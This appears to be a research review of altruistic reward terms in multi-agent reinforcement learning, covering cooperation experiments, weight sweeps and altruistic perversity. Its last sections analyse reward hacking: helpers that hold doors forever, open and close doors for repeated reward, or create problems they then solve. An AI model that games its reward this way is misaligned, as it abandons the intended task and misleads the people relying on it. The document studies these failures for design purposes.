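In another version, the stag ran away, and the agents never learned to hunt because they almost never reached it at the same time. This version is the most like a sparse-reward task. Altruism can change how an agent weighs a joint reward against a safe one, but it can't do this for agents that have never caught the stag. In the other games, agents could earn small rewards from the start, and the difficulty was that these led them away from better ones.

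### When sharing rewards is not enough

Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, calculated an upper bound on how often selfish agents find the better equilibrium in a stag hunt. Each agent gets a reward of 4 if both hunt and 1 if both forage. If only one hunts, the forager gets 3 and the hunter gets a penalty. With a penalty of 5, policy gradient with random starting policies reaches joint hunting at most 27% of the time. With a penalty of 100, the bound is 2%.

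Reward sharing did not solve the harder games. One of these, based on Markov Stag Hunt, was used to compare several methods, including a shared reward and a count-based novelty bonus. The best method trained agents on several altered versions of the rewards, chose the policy that did best under the original rewards, and continued training that policy on the original rewards. The agents learned to hunt together when the apples were worthless and there was no penalty for meeting the monster alone.

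Tang and colleagues also tested a two-player version of Agar.io, an online game in which players control cells that grow by eating smaller ones. Two players can surround prey together, but the larger one can then eat its partner. In the standard version, the best altered reward was full sharing, where each agent receives the average of both rewards. Agents trained this way earned 3.8 each, measured by the original rewards. After further training on those selfish rewards, they earned 4.3 and still cooperated about as often. Agents with a novelty bonus earned 2.8, but a group of selfish agents trained in parallel also produced a pair that earned 3.8. The altruistic reward therefore helped as a temporary aid, but most of its advantage appeared only after the agents returned to the original rewards.

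In a version with no penalty for losing mass, selfish agents earned a reward of 3.3 and never cooperated, and a novelty bonus did not help. Sharing the rewards and removing the bonus for eating the partner raised the reward to 5.1. Removing only that bonus raised it to 6.0, and to 8.9 after further training on the original rewards. When a particular temptation keeps agents from cooperating, removing it during training may therefore work better than making the agents care about each other.

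### Places where agents affect one another

*Influence-Based Multi-Agent Exploration* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) comes closest to testing an altruistic term alongside a sparse task reward. In one of its tasks, two agents start in the left half of a 30-by-30 maze and earn a team reward only when both have reached the right half. The door between the halves is open only while an agent stands on a switch, and each half has one switch. One agent must stand on the left switch to let the other through, and the second must then stand on the right switch to let the first follow. A novelty bonus gives neither agent any particular reason to stand on a switch.

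Wang and colleagues add a term for the agent's effect on its partner. Agent 1 receives the task reward, its own curiosity bonus, and

$$b\left[u_2 + \gamma\left(1 - \frac{p(s_2' \mid s_2, a_2)}{p(s_2' \mid s_1, a_1, s_2, a_2)}\right)V_2(s')\right]$$

Here $u_2$ is the partner's curiosity bonus and $V_2$ is the partner's expected return from the new state. The fraction divides the probability of the partner's next state when agent 1 is ignored by its probability when agent 1 is taken into account. Suppose the partner has a 10% chance of getting through the door if we ignore agent 1, but always gets through when agent 1 is on the switch. The factor in round brackets is then $1 - 0.1/1 = 0.9$. If agent 1 is in a far corner and has no effect on the partner, the factor is 0, however good the partner's new state is.

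Agents with this reward learned to get through the door. When Wang and colleagues removed the factor, so that each agent simply received its partner's curiosity bonus and expected return, the agents did not learn the task. That reward varied with everything the partner did, most of which the helper did not influence. An altruistic term may therefore guide exploration better if it rewards only the helper's contribution to the recipient's benefit.

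A simpler version rewarded any influence on the partner's movement, whether or not the partner benefited. Agents learned this task faster with it, because every way of influencing the partner involved a switch and the door. In a second maze, only one of three side rooms led to a reward. After 7,400 updates, the simpler reward still favoured all three doors equally, while the version that took the partner's future into account had come to favour the useful door and performed better.

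The benefit in these experiments came mostly from curiosity. The agents shared one task reward, so the partner could not have earned it sooner than the helper. Early on, the partner's situation was informative because the partner received a bonus for seeing new places. The experiments also gave every agent access to the others' states and values during training.

### Rewarding effects instead of benefits

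*PIMAEX* (2025) points out that there is much less research on exploration by several agents than by one. Much of the multi-agent research rewards agents for affecting one another, whether or not the effect is good for anyone.

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reward an agent for changing what others do. The training code compares another agent's action probabilities, given what the influencer actually did, with the average over everything the influencer might have done:

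$$c_k = \sum_{j \ne k} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(a_j \mid a_k, s_j)\;\big\|\;p(a_j \mid s_j)\,\big]$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Suppose the other agent can only go left or right. If it goes left 90% of the time after the influencer's move but 50% of the time on average, the influencer's reward is 0.53 bits.

The experiments compared agents given an influence reward with ordinary agents and with agents that could see one another's actions but received no influence reward. They used the river-cleaning game Cleanup and the apple-picking game Harvest. The influence reward significantly increased the total reward in both games, and without it agents hardly learned anything in Harvest. When each agent predicted the others' reactions with its own model, the groups also exceeded the best earlier totals of 275 in Cleanup and 750 in Harvest, which came from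 agents that needed to see one another's rewards.

One influencer learned to move only when it was going for an apple, so others could tell from its movements where to find food. But an agent can also gain influence by getting in someone's way, and Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that influence can be uncooperative. They argue that messages are safer because the listener can ignore them. When agents earned the influence reward through messages, those that were influenced more tended to earn more themselves, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. Influence may therefore be a reasonable proxy for benefit when the recipient can ignore it.

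The rewards in Cleanup and Harvest are only partly sparse. In Wang and colleagues' two-room maze, agents with the social influence reward did not learn the task, even with a curiosity bonus. *Influence-Based Reinforcement Learning for Intrinsically-Motivated Agents* (2021) tests several methods on sparse box-pushing and navigation tasks, and reports a success rate of only 0.25 for the social influence reward.

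In *Intrinsic Motivation for Encouraging Synergistic Behavior*, Chitnis, Tulsiani and colleagues (2020) reward two agents for results they could not have produced by acting one after the other, such as opening a bottle by holding it and twisting its cap at the same time. Their code first learns to predict what each agent's actions do when it acts alone. It then chains the two predictions and rewards the agents when the real outcome differs from this combined prediction. A second version replaces the real outcome with a learned prediction of the joint outcome.

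Chitnis and colleagues used six tasks, each with a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. In four, two robot arms opened a bottle, turned a corkscrew, or lifted a ball or a heavy bar. In the other two, simulated creatures pushed a block or played football. Agents given a bonus for joint effects needed as little as a fifth of the samples needed by agents trained on the task reward alone. Agents given an ordinary surprise bonus did worse than those given no bonus. This is strong evidence that attraction to joint effects can help with a sparse reward, but a single policy controlled both agents, so there was no separate recipient to benefit. Without the task reward, the agents still acted jointly but did not solve the tasks.

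*MIR* (Mutual Intrinsic Reward; Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2025) rewards an agent when a teammate sees something new. Teams of two or three agents explore grid mazes with keys, doors and switches, and earn the task reward only when every agent has reached the goal. The task reward is between 1 and 2, and is higher for faster teams. Chen and colleagues added MIR to two existing novelty bonuses, NovelD and DEIR. The table shows the best average reward each method reached on six of the 15 maps.

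| Map | Task reward only | NovelD | NovelD + MIR | DEIR | DEIR + MIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKeyB, 6×6 | 0.80 | 1.32 | 1.97 | 1.61 | 1.75 |
| DoorSwitch, 8×8 | 0.59 | 1.42 | 1.33 | 0.40 | 1.54 |
| DoorSwitchC, 8×8 | 0.03 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| DoorSwitch, 12×12 | 0.01 | 0.94 | 1.26 | 0.13 | 1.44 |
| DoorSwitch, 16×16 | 0.04 | 0.44 | 1.25 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| DoorSwitchB, 16×16 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.18 |

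Adding the term to NovelD raised the score on 10 of the 15 maps and lowered it on four. Adding it to DEIR raised the score on 14 and lowered it on one. The scores come from each method's best run, and some of the differences are tiny. A new view for a teammate is closer to a benefit than mere influence is, since opening a locked room gives the teammate more to explore. However, the formula does not check whether the agent caused the new view, so the agent can also earn a reward when a teammate explores on its own. Chen and colleagues warn that the term may do harm in tasks that don't require cooperation.

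In *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration*, Aydeniz, Loftin and Tumer (2026) try to reward each agent for its own contribution to the team's exploration. They compare how likely an agent's current observation is, given what its teammates see, with how likely its previous observation would have been. In their main task, rovers earn a team reward at the end of an episode if enough of them observe a point of interest at the same time. When there was one such point and it required three to six rovers, rovers rewarded for varying their own observations failed to observe it, but rovers with the new reward learned to. The new reward also did better in three smaller games against an adversary.

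Two details make these results harder to interpret. The rovers' bonus was multiplied by the value of a point of interest when they came within range, so it contained some information about the task. Aydeniz and colleagues also describe a reward for observations that fit the team's joint behaviour, but their procedure reverses the sign of the comparison, which would favour observations that fit less well. Either way, the rovers shared one task and the bonus did not measure whether any of them was better off. The experiments support rewarding coordinated exploration, but they do not show whether concern for a teammate would produce it.

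### When to expect no speed-up

If the recipient benefits as rarely as the task reward occurs, rewarding the helper for that benefit gives it nothing to learn from early on. For example, when the parcels are going to the distant room itself, a helper choosing doors at random first earns the altruistic reward after the same 1.4 million steps. The agents in Escape Room that added only one another's predicted rewards also had this problem. Rewarding the helper for the recipient's options or curiosity can avoid this problem.

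Rewarding an agent for a benefit unrelated to the task can slow learning. Peysakhovich and Lerer, like Wei and colleagues, warn that payoffs an agent barely affects add noise to its reward. Suppose the helper's and recipient's returns vary independently between episodes, with variances of 1 and 4. At $b = 1$, the total has a variance of 5, so the helper needs five times as many episodes to estimate the average total as precisely as it could estimate its own average return. In the cat experiment, less selfish robots also learned more slowly, although the selfish ones had an easier way to survive.

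Finally, the helper may be unable to tell which of its actions benefited the recipient. Malenfant and Richards built a task around this problem in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*. Two agents each have a locked door, but there is only one key. An agent earns 0.5 for opening its own door, and both earn another 1 once both doors are open. The agent that uses the key first therefore has to drop it for the other. An agent that finds the key on the floor cannot tell whether anyone has used it before, and it sees only the nine squares around itself.

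Malenfant and Richards tried nine learning algorithms, several of them designed to work out which agent deserves credit for a team's success. With all nine, agents opened both doors less often than agents acting at random, and with some they almost stopped dropping the key. Telling the agents whether their door was open and whether they held the key did not help. Telling them their own last action helped only with a basic policy-gradient method, which then did much better than random. Its results still varied a lot between runs, but correcting for how the shared reward changes as agents learn made them more consistent.

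None of these agents had a separate altruistic term, but each agent's shared reward already depended on its partner's success. Once the helper has opened its own door, a bonus for the partner opening its door would arrive at the same step as the shared reward. The total reward would be larger but no earlier, and the helper would have no better way to connect it with dropping the key. A reward based on the partner's options might work better because the helper could receive it as soon as the key is on the floor, provided the helper can tell that its partner can reach the key.

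## How much weight should the other's benefit get?

Raising the weight $b$ affects the helper's own task return, the recipient's return and the group's total, and these need not move together. Suppose the helper in the ten-door building can choose among three policies:

| Helper's policy | Helper's task return | Recipient's return | Total | Best policy when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the parcel robot | 0.91 | 0 | 0.91 | $b$ is below 0.05 |
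| Hold a door for five steps | 0.87 | 0.91 | 1.78 | $b$ is between 0.05 and 4.6 |
| Hold doors for ten steps, so the parcel arrives one step sooner | 0.83 | 0.92 | 1.75 | $b$ is above 4.6 |

If the recipient's behaviour stays the same and the helper always finds its best policy, a higher $b$ can never raise the helper's task return or lower the recipient's return. Their total return is highest at $b=1$, because the helper then maximises it directly. In a group of $n$ agents, the equivalent is a share of $w=(n-1)/n$, which gives everyone's reward equal weight and so fully aligns the agents.

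This suggests that a designer who wants the highest total reward should align the agents fully. But when several agents learn at once, they often do better with less than full alignment.

### Groups that earned more with some self-interest

In *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, Radke, Larson and Brecht (2023) divided agents into teams and gave each agent a mixture of its own reward, its team's mean reward and the whole group's mean reward. They call the proportions of this mixture the agent's credo. They compared 21 credos, and every agent in a group had the same one.

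One of their environments was the river-cleaning game Cleanup, with six agents in three teams of two. Groups whose agents put a weight of 0.2 on their own reward and 0.8 on the group's mean earned 33% more than fully aligned groups, and those that put the 0.8 on their team's mean instead earned 30% more. Fully selfish groups earned the least. An agent's own reward is part of both means, so the share on other agents' rewards was $w=0.67$ in the first mixture and $w=0.4$ in the second, compared with 0.83 for full alignment.

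Radke and colleagues attribute the gain to how the agents divided the work. In a typical fully aligned run, four agents cleaned the river and only two picked apples. The cleaners had little reason to start picking because they already received a share of those apples. With slight self-interest, two agents cleaned and four picked. With more self-interest (0.4 on their own reward and 0.6 on the team's), too few agents cleaned, and most of the gain disappeared. Radke and colleagues also suggest that when more agents share a reward, each has more trouble learning which of its own actions helped.

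The other environment was a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which 25 agents met in random pairs and chose whether to cooperate. Fully aligned agents learned to cooperate with everyone, which gives the highest possible total reward. Self-interest therefore seems to help in Cleanup because it is hard to learn to divide the work, not because caring equally about everyone is a mistake in general.

### A threshold and then a plateau

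Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, had each agent give away a share $w$ of its reward, split equally among the others, and looked for the smallest $w$ that makes selfish agents cooperate. They first trained agents selfishly, then raised $w$ in steps and trained for another 9,000 episodes at each step. The table shows the group's total reward near the threshold in two seven-agent games, averaged over five runs.

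| Share $w$ | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commons Harvest | 208 | 295 | 540 | 510 | 524 | – |
| Clean Up | – | 3,646 | 4,173 | 4,613 | 4,289 | 4,313 |

Both peaks are below full alignment, which is 0.86 for seven agents. The sharp rise before each peak is a clearer result than the peak itself, because totals at shares just above the peak are not significantly lower. Agents had also trained for longer when they reached the higher shares. In separate runs that started from policies trained alone, agents did best at the estimated threshold, though full alignment also produced cooperation. A slightly lower share also worked, but more slowly, so the threshold depends partly on where training starts.

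In Clean Up, one agent became a full-time cleaner and ate no apples, so its own task return was zero, while the group did well. If the designer had added the altruistic term to help that agent collect apples, the weight would have been far too high.

Sharing did not help in the third game, Externality Mushrooms. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same kind grow, so even selfish agents gained in the long run from eating the kind that rewarded everyone. They had already learned to do this before Willis and colleagues introduced sharing, and higher shares slightly lowered the total reward.

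None of these results shows which weight helps an agent find a sparse reward. Apples give rewards frequently once they are growing, and Willis and colleagues started the Clean Up agents from a policy that could already clean and harvest. The threshold also varies with the game. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) finds that in some games the threshold doesn't have to rise with the number of agents, while in others large groups may have to share almost all their rewards.

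The way rewards are combined matters as well. Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, add up the logarithms of the agents' expected returns, so a gain counts for more when it goes to an agent that has little. Suppose two players each get 3 if both cooperate, while a player who defects alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 1. With ordinary sums, cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator once the weight on the other's payoff reaches $(4-3)/(3-1)=0.5$. With logarithms, the threshold is

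$$\frac{\log 4-\log 3}{\log 3-\log 1}\approx 0.26$$

Xu and colleagues then trained seven agents in Cleanup, varying the weight that each agent put on the logarithm of every other agent's return. The agents collected the most apples at a weight of 0.7 and the fewest at 1, which is full alignment. With a less stable learning algorithm, 0.5 was best. Fully aligned agents still collected about 120 apples per episode with logarithms. With ordinary sums they collected about 40, and only two of the seven learned to harvest. The best weight therefore depends on the formula and the learning algorithm as well as the game.

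### Social value orientation as a target

An earlier section described social value orientation as an angle $\phi$ with $b=\tan\phi$. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, use the angle differently, as a target for how rewards should be distributed. Agent $i$ receives

$$r_i-k\,\big|\theta_{\text{target}}-\theta\big|,\qquad \theta=\arctan\!\left(\frac{\bar r_{\text{others}}}{r_i}\right)$$

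where $\bar r_{\text{others}}$ is the mean reward of the others and $k$ sets the strength of the penalty. If everyone earns the same, $\theta$ is 45°, and an agent with a target of 90° pays a penalty for the 45° gap. Because the angle depends only on a ratio, doubling everyone's reward leaves the penalty unchanged. An agent can also reduce its penalty by earning less itself, without making anyone better off.

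McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents and drew five at random for each episode. Every agent in a uniform population had the same target, while targets in a mixed population varied around a mean. The agents played Cleanup and HarvestPatch, an apple game in which a patch dies once agents eat its last apple. The equality score is 1 when all agents earn the same.

| Population and mean target | HarvestPatch: total | HarvestPatch: equality | Cleanup: total | Cleanup: equality |
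|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| Uniform, 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Uniform, 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, 15° | 553 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.34 |
| Mixed, 30° | 659 | 0.94 | 2 | 0.40 |
| Mixed, 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, 60° | 861 | 0.91 | 319 | 0.64 |
| Mixed, 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The uniform 90° populations had high total reward but low equality, because a few agents took most of the apples. The others neglected their own apple-picking and worked for the group, whoever they were playing with. Researchers call this a lazy-agent problem, although these agents may be working hard at cleaning. In HarvestPatch, ranking populations by total reward would put this one first, even though most of its agents did badly at their own task.

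McKee and colleagues credit diversity for the mixed populations' better results. In HarvestPatch, the median agent earned 27.8 in mixed populations and 15.8 in uniform ones. In Cleanup, it earned 14.4 in mixed populations and 4.2 in uniform ones. But they did not train a uniform population at 75°, so the large advantage in Cleanup could come from the average target rather than from diversity. The two kinds of population can be compared directly only at 45°, where the mixed ones did slightly better in HarvestPatch and both earned almost nothing in Cleanup.

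### Taking the weight from human guilt

A designer could also choose the weight that makes an agent behave most like a person. *Calibrating Artificial Guilt* derived its weight from the happiness ratings of the 40 participants in its lottery task, not directly from their choices. It used a regression to estimate how much a partner's bad outcome lowered a participant's happiness, both when the participant had made the choice and when the partner had made it. It then used the difference between the two estimates, 1.118, as the weight.

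In the matching game, two agents take turns choosing between a safe payoff and a lottery for both of them. Rewards arrive every round, so they are not sparse. If the deciding agent picks the lottery and its partner gets less than the lottery's average payoff, the decider loses the shortfall multiplied by the weight. This penalises harming the partner but does not reward helping it.

| Weight | Total return | Safe choices | Difference between the agents' returns |
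|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.7 | 10.1% | 2.55 |
| 0.5 | 20.4 | 15.0% | 2.20 |
| 1 | 20.1 | 39.8% | 1.78 |
| 1.118 | 18.4 | 45.9% | 1.55 |

A weight of 0 gives the highest total, but a weight of 1.118 gives the closest match to people, who chose the safe option 48.4% of the time. The totals may include the guilt penalty, which would explain part of their fall as the weight increased. Safe choices were still rising toward the human rate at 1.118, the largest weight tried, so a somewhat larger weight might have matched people better.

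The estimate is very uncertain, with a standard error of 7.39, so the data are also compatible with no guilt effect. Each weight had only one training run. The experiment shows that the weight affects how closely agents match people, but it does not show that happiness ratings can reveal the right weight.

### When altruists leave the group worse off

In the cases so far, too much altruism did harm because agents learned poorly. It can also do harm when every agent responds perfectly to its incentives but only some of them are altruistic, an effect researchers call altruistic perversity.

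Hill, Brown and Paarporn (2024), in *Conditions for Altruistic Perversity in Two-Strategy Population Games*, study a large population whose members cooperate or defect. Selfish members maximise their own payoff, and altruists choose whichever action would raise the average payoff. In one example, two cooperators get 21 each and two defectors get 20 each. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator gets 1 and the defector 22. If a fraction $u$ cooperates, the average payoff is

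$$W(u)=18u^2-17u+20$$

A selfish population defects and averages 20. If everyone cooperated, the average would be 21, but the average exceeds 20 only when more than 94% cooperate. Suppose 60% are altruists and all of them cooperate. The selfish members then average 21.2, slightly more than if everyone defected, but the altruists average only 13.0, which brings the population's average down to 16.3. No altruist has a reason to stop cooperating, because one more defector would lower that average further.

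Hill and colleagues prove that in two-choice games, altruists can make the outcome worse than in a selfish population only if there are enough of them and $W$ is convex, so that each additional cooperator adds more to the average than the one before. In their example, the worst case is 20% below the selfish average, when about 47% cooperate. That equilibrium is unstable because altruists would gain from moving either way, but the one with 60% cooperating is stable.

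Something similar can happen in traffic. *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Brown, 2020) models altruistic drivers who count the delay they cause others as well as their own. A network of three roads is enough to show the problem. Half the drivers are altruists, who choose between a shared road and a road that always takes 19 minutes. The other half are selfish and choose between the shared road and a third road that always takes 10 minutes. The shared road's travel time is proportional to its traffic, and it takes 10 minutes when half of all drivers use it.

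If everyone were selfish, the drivers who could take the long road would use the shared one, and everyone's trip would take 10 minutes. When those drivers are altruists, they take the long road to spare others the delay. The selfish drivers then fill the shared road until it takes 10 minutes again, so they gain nothing, while the altruists' trip now takes 19. The average rises to 14.5 minutes. If all the drivers were altruists, the average would be just under 10.

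Brown proves that partial altruism can increase total delay the most when exactly half the traffic is altruistic. In the networks he studies, if delays grow linearly with traffic, partial altruism can raise the total delay to 1.5 times what it would be if all traffic were selfish. The possible increase falls to zero as the altruistic fraction approaches 0 or 1.

This problem doesn't occur in every network. *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Hill and Brown, 2024) finds that altruists are guaranteed to reduce congestion in networks where all drivers can use every route and no part resembles Braess's paradox, in which an extra road slows everyone down. For simple games in which each player picks a single resource, *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (2011) proves a worst-case bound that improves steadily as more players become altruistic.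 When delays grow linearly with load, the total delay is at most 4/3 of the optimum if nobody is altruistic and equals the optimum if everyone is.

These models show that a weight that works when all the agents share it may fail for a single helper among selfish agents, who can take whatever the helper gives up without passing the benefit on. However, the models don't include sparse rewards or exploration.

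### Inferring the weight from behaviour

A designer who doesn't know how much weight an agent gives to others may be able to find out by watching it. Suppose the helper always works with the same parcel robot and keeps holding doors for it. The helper may value deliveries, or it may just earn a reward for holding doors. If it also holds doors for a robot that can open them itself, it becomes more likely that the helper is rewarded for holding doors.

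Villin and Dimitrakakis turn this idea into a theorem. They define an agent's altruism level as the weight $b$ it puts on the others' average reward. For games with $n$ players, they observe $n+1$ agents in different groups, so that each agent appears in at least two. If each agent's partners behave differently enough between groups, the agents' behaviour determines every altruism level exactly, and each agent's own rewards up to an added constant. In one group, adjusting the estimated rewards could make a wrong altruism level fit the behaviour, but the same adjustment would fail in another group, where the partners have different rewards.

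Their best method first estimates which policies could have produced the recorded behaviour, then looks for rewards and altruism levels that make those policies nearly optimal. In random three-player games, its error in estimating altruism was 0.024, where 1 is the error from random guessing. The error was 0.352 when the same amount of data came from a single group.

The method was also tested on three simulated chefs who worked in pairs and were slightly hostile to one another. From recordings of all three pairs, it built AI partners ranging from strongly hostile to strongly helpful, and these were about as hostile or helpful to the chefs as intended. The adversarial behaviour mentioned in the first section came from a rival method that used recordings of only one pair.

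The theorem assumes that agents know one another's rewards, give every partner's reward the same weight and have settled into stable behaviour. The simulated agents met these conditions, but people and agents that are still learning may not.

### How to run a weight sweep

Since theory rarely supplies the right weight, a designer has to test several, in a procedure called a weight sweep:

1. **Put the rewards on a comparable scale.** The designer measures typical task and altruistic returns, rescales them if necessary, and keeps the scale fixed throughout.
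2. **Try widely spaced weights.** A reasonable first set is $b=0$, 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3, 1 and 3. In a group of $n$ agents where $b$ multiplies the others' mean reward, the set should also include $b=n-1$, which is full alignment. If the results jump between two neighbouring weights, as they did in Commons Harvest, the designer tries more weights between them.
3. **Repeat each weight.** Every weight gets the same amount of training and at least five random seeds. The other agents should be the kind the helper will meet in use, because a weight chosen among altruists may not suit a helper among selfish agents.
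4. **Plot three curves against $b$.** These are the helper's task return, the recipient's return and the group's total, all without the altruistic term. The recipient's return has to come from its actual reward and not from the estimate used in training. Plotting individual runs as well as averages shows whether some runs never reached a sparse reward.

The weight is too high when the helper's task return keeps falling but the recipient's barely rises. In the ten-door example, this happens at $b=4.6$, where the helper loses 0.04 and the recipient gains 0.01. At a high enough weight, the helper may abandon its task.

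When the task reward is sparse, the helper's task return may start near zero and rise with the altruistic weight before it falls, because a moderate weight helps the helper find the reward. If the altruistic term is only a training aid, the best weight is the one that gives the highest task return after the designer removes the term and finishes training. If the recipient's benefit is part of the goal, the designer has to decide how much task return to give up for it. A designer who wants the highest group total can follow Willis and colleagues and choose the smallest weight whose total is not significantly below the best, then check it in fresh training runs.

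## How can the altruistic term distort the intended objective?

A helper trained to maximize the sum of task and altruistic rewards can sacrifice task reward if altruistic reward makes up the difference. The best policy for the sum may therefore not be the best for the task, even when the altruistic reward has a small positive weight. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022) make this point about novelty bonuses in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that the risk comes from added rewards that persist. An altruistic reward can persist, whereas novelty usually wears off.

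### Holding a door forever

Suppose the helper stands in the entrance hall, ten steps from its target room. Entering the room pays 1 and ends the episode. With $\gamma = 0.99$, setting off at once is worth $0.99^9$, or 0.914. The helper can also stay and hold a door open for someone, which earns an altruistic reward of $0.05b$ per step. Holding the door forever is worth

$$\frac{0.05b}{1-0.99} = 5b$$

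The two policies are equally good when $b$ is about 0.18. At any higher weight, the optimal helper never finishes its task.

Helping for a while and then leaving is no way out. If the helper holds the door for $n$ steps and then sets off, its return is

$$(1-0.99^n)\cdot 5b + 0.99^n\cdot 0.914$$

The return from leaving after a delay is a weighted average of the returns from leaving at once and never leaving, so it can't be better than both. With $b = 0.3$, leaving at once gives 0.91, leaving after 20 steps gives 1.02, and never leaving gives 1.5. The best policy therefore changes abruptly, from going straight to the room at $b = 0.18$ to never going at $b = 0.19$.

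The helper in the previous section held a door for five steps and then left, because its altruistic reward was for a single event, the parcel's arrival. An agent rewarded for a continuing state keeps receiving the reward for as long as that state lasts.

The threshold also falls as the task gets farther away. If the room is 100 steps away, the helper abandons it at any weight above 0.07. If the room is ten steps away but $\gamma$ is 0.999, the threshold is 0.02. Designers are most likely to want an extra reward when the task reward is distant, which is also when the extra reward displaces it most easily.

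In some tasks, an added reward can't change the optimum. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) analyses an agent that has to reproduce a dictated sequence of tokens. Each further correct token raises the task return and never reduces the bonus. The paper proves that the same policies are therefore optimal whatever the bonus's weight, although with a sparse task reward this also requires a high enough discount factor. The door example is different because the helper can earn altruistic reward without making progress on its task.

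### Finishing late, or avoiding the end

With a time limit, the helper delays the task instead of abandoning it. Suppose the episode ends after 100 steps and the helper can see the clock. For any $b$ between 0.18 and 1.9, its best policy is to hold the door for 90 steps, then leave just in time to reach the room. Its success rate is still 100%, but its task return falls from 0.91 to 0.37.

The helper may also put off finishing to avoid a negative reward. In one method from Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, the helper receives the recipient's expected return when its own episode ends. If that return is negative, the helper can avoid it by never finishing. Suppose the parcel robot's expected return after the helper finishes is $-5$. Entering the target room then gives the helper about $1 - 5b$, which is negative when $b$ exceeds 0.2, in which case the helper stays out.

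Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that the best policy finishes the task if finishing is possible, future rewards count in full ($\gamma = 1$), and the helper receives a negative reward at every step. Never finishing would then give an infinitely negative total reward. The proof doesn't cover a sparse task reward, because it is zero at almost every step.

### Repeating a helpful act, or creating the need for it

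Suppose the altruistic term gives the helper a reward of $0.2b$ whenever it opens a closed door for the parcel robot, and closing a door carries no penalty. The helper can then repeatedly open and close the same door, receiving $0.2b$ every second step, or about $10b$ in total. At any weight above 0.09, this is more than it would receive for walking to the target room. The parcel robot gains nothing from any opening after the first.

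Agents have learned loops like this from rewards unrelated to altruism. *ELLA* (2021) cites an agent that learned to ride a bicycle in circles around its goal because it kept collecting an added reward on the way. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes an agent in a boat-racing game that repeatedly circled a small area to pick up the same items and never completed the race.

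The altruistic term can also reward a single helpful act repeatedly. Tong and colleagues score each action by comparing it with doing nothing at that step. They rejected a comparison with how the world would look if the helper had never acted, because the same effect could then count at every later step. Under that comparison, freeing a person from a vat on the third step would still earn reward on the fiftieth, because the person would otherwise still be trapped. The helper would then have a reason to delay reaching its goal.

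A helper can cause the problem that it then solves. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives the example of a cleaning robot that makes messes because it earns reward for clearing them up. In the ten-door building, the helper could shut an open door as the parcel robot approaches, wait for the parcel robot to stop, then reopen the door and collect $0.2b$. The parcel robot would arrive later than it would have without the helper.

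Reopening a door and shutting it in advance both increase the helper's reward only because this term rewards acts of help. If the helper instead received a share of the parcel robot's delivery reward, extra openings would add nothing to its return and a delay would reduce it.

### When the proxy rises and the recipient gains nothing

Designers often can't use the recipient's own reward, and a proxy for it can increase without benefiting the recipient. An earlier section described helpers that kept a recipient away from its apple because the apple was in a dead end, where the recipient would have few options.

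*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) reports a related failure in a method for preventing damage, tested in gridworlds. The method rewarded an agent for keeping possible future tasks achievable, where each task was to reach a randomly chosen state. The reward depended on the agent's own options rather than a recipient's, but it resembles the option counts that designers use for recipients.

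In one gridworld, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a person, who eats it. Eating the sushi rules out any future task involving it, so in every episode the agent with the added reward took a longer route to its goal to move the dish off the belt. An agent without the added reward never did this. In another gridworld, the same added reward worked as intended and stopped the agent from breaking a vase.

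The agent that took the sushi still earned its full task reward. Krakovna and colleagues had picked the highest weight that allowed this. That procedure keeps the helper from abandoning its task but does not protect anyone else in the environment.

Krakovna and colleagues say that an added reward creates an *interference incentive* if, when the task reward is zero, it makes some other policy better than a default policy such as doing nothing. In their two-state example, the default action moves the world permanently from the first state to the second, but the agent can prevent the change. By their formula, with $\gamma = 0.99$, the agent has an incentive to prevent it unless the future task is at least 100 times as likely to be in the second state as in the first.

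A recipient's choices can also be a misleading proxy for what benefits it. *Machine Love* (2023) simulates agents with a hierarchy of needs in a gridworld containing places that satisfy those needs. Some places are highly attractive but satisfy the need for belonging only slowly. The agents prefer these places, spend longer in them, and have less time left for their higher needs. A helper that inferred benefit from these choices would conclude that the attractive places were good for the recipient and would provide more of them.

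### When the recipient asks for too much

A helper that can't see what a recipient needs may rely on the recipient's signals, and the recipient can then get more help by signalling more. Biologists study this problem with the Sir Philip Sidney game. As *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories* describes it, a child is either needy or healthy, and only the child knows which. The child can stay silent or send a signal that lowers its own fitness. A parent then decides whether to give the child a resource, which is worth more to a needy child than to a healthy one.

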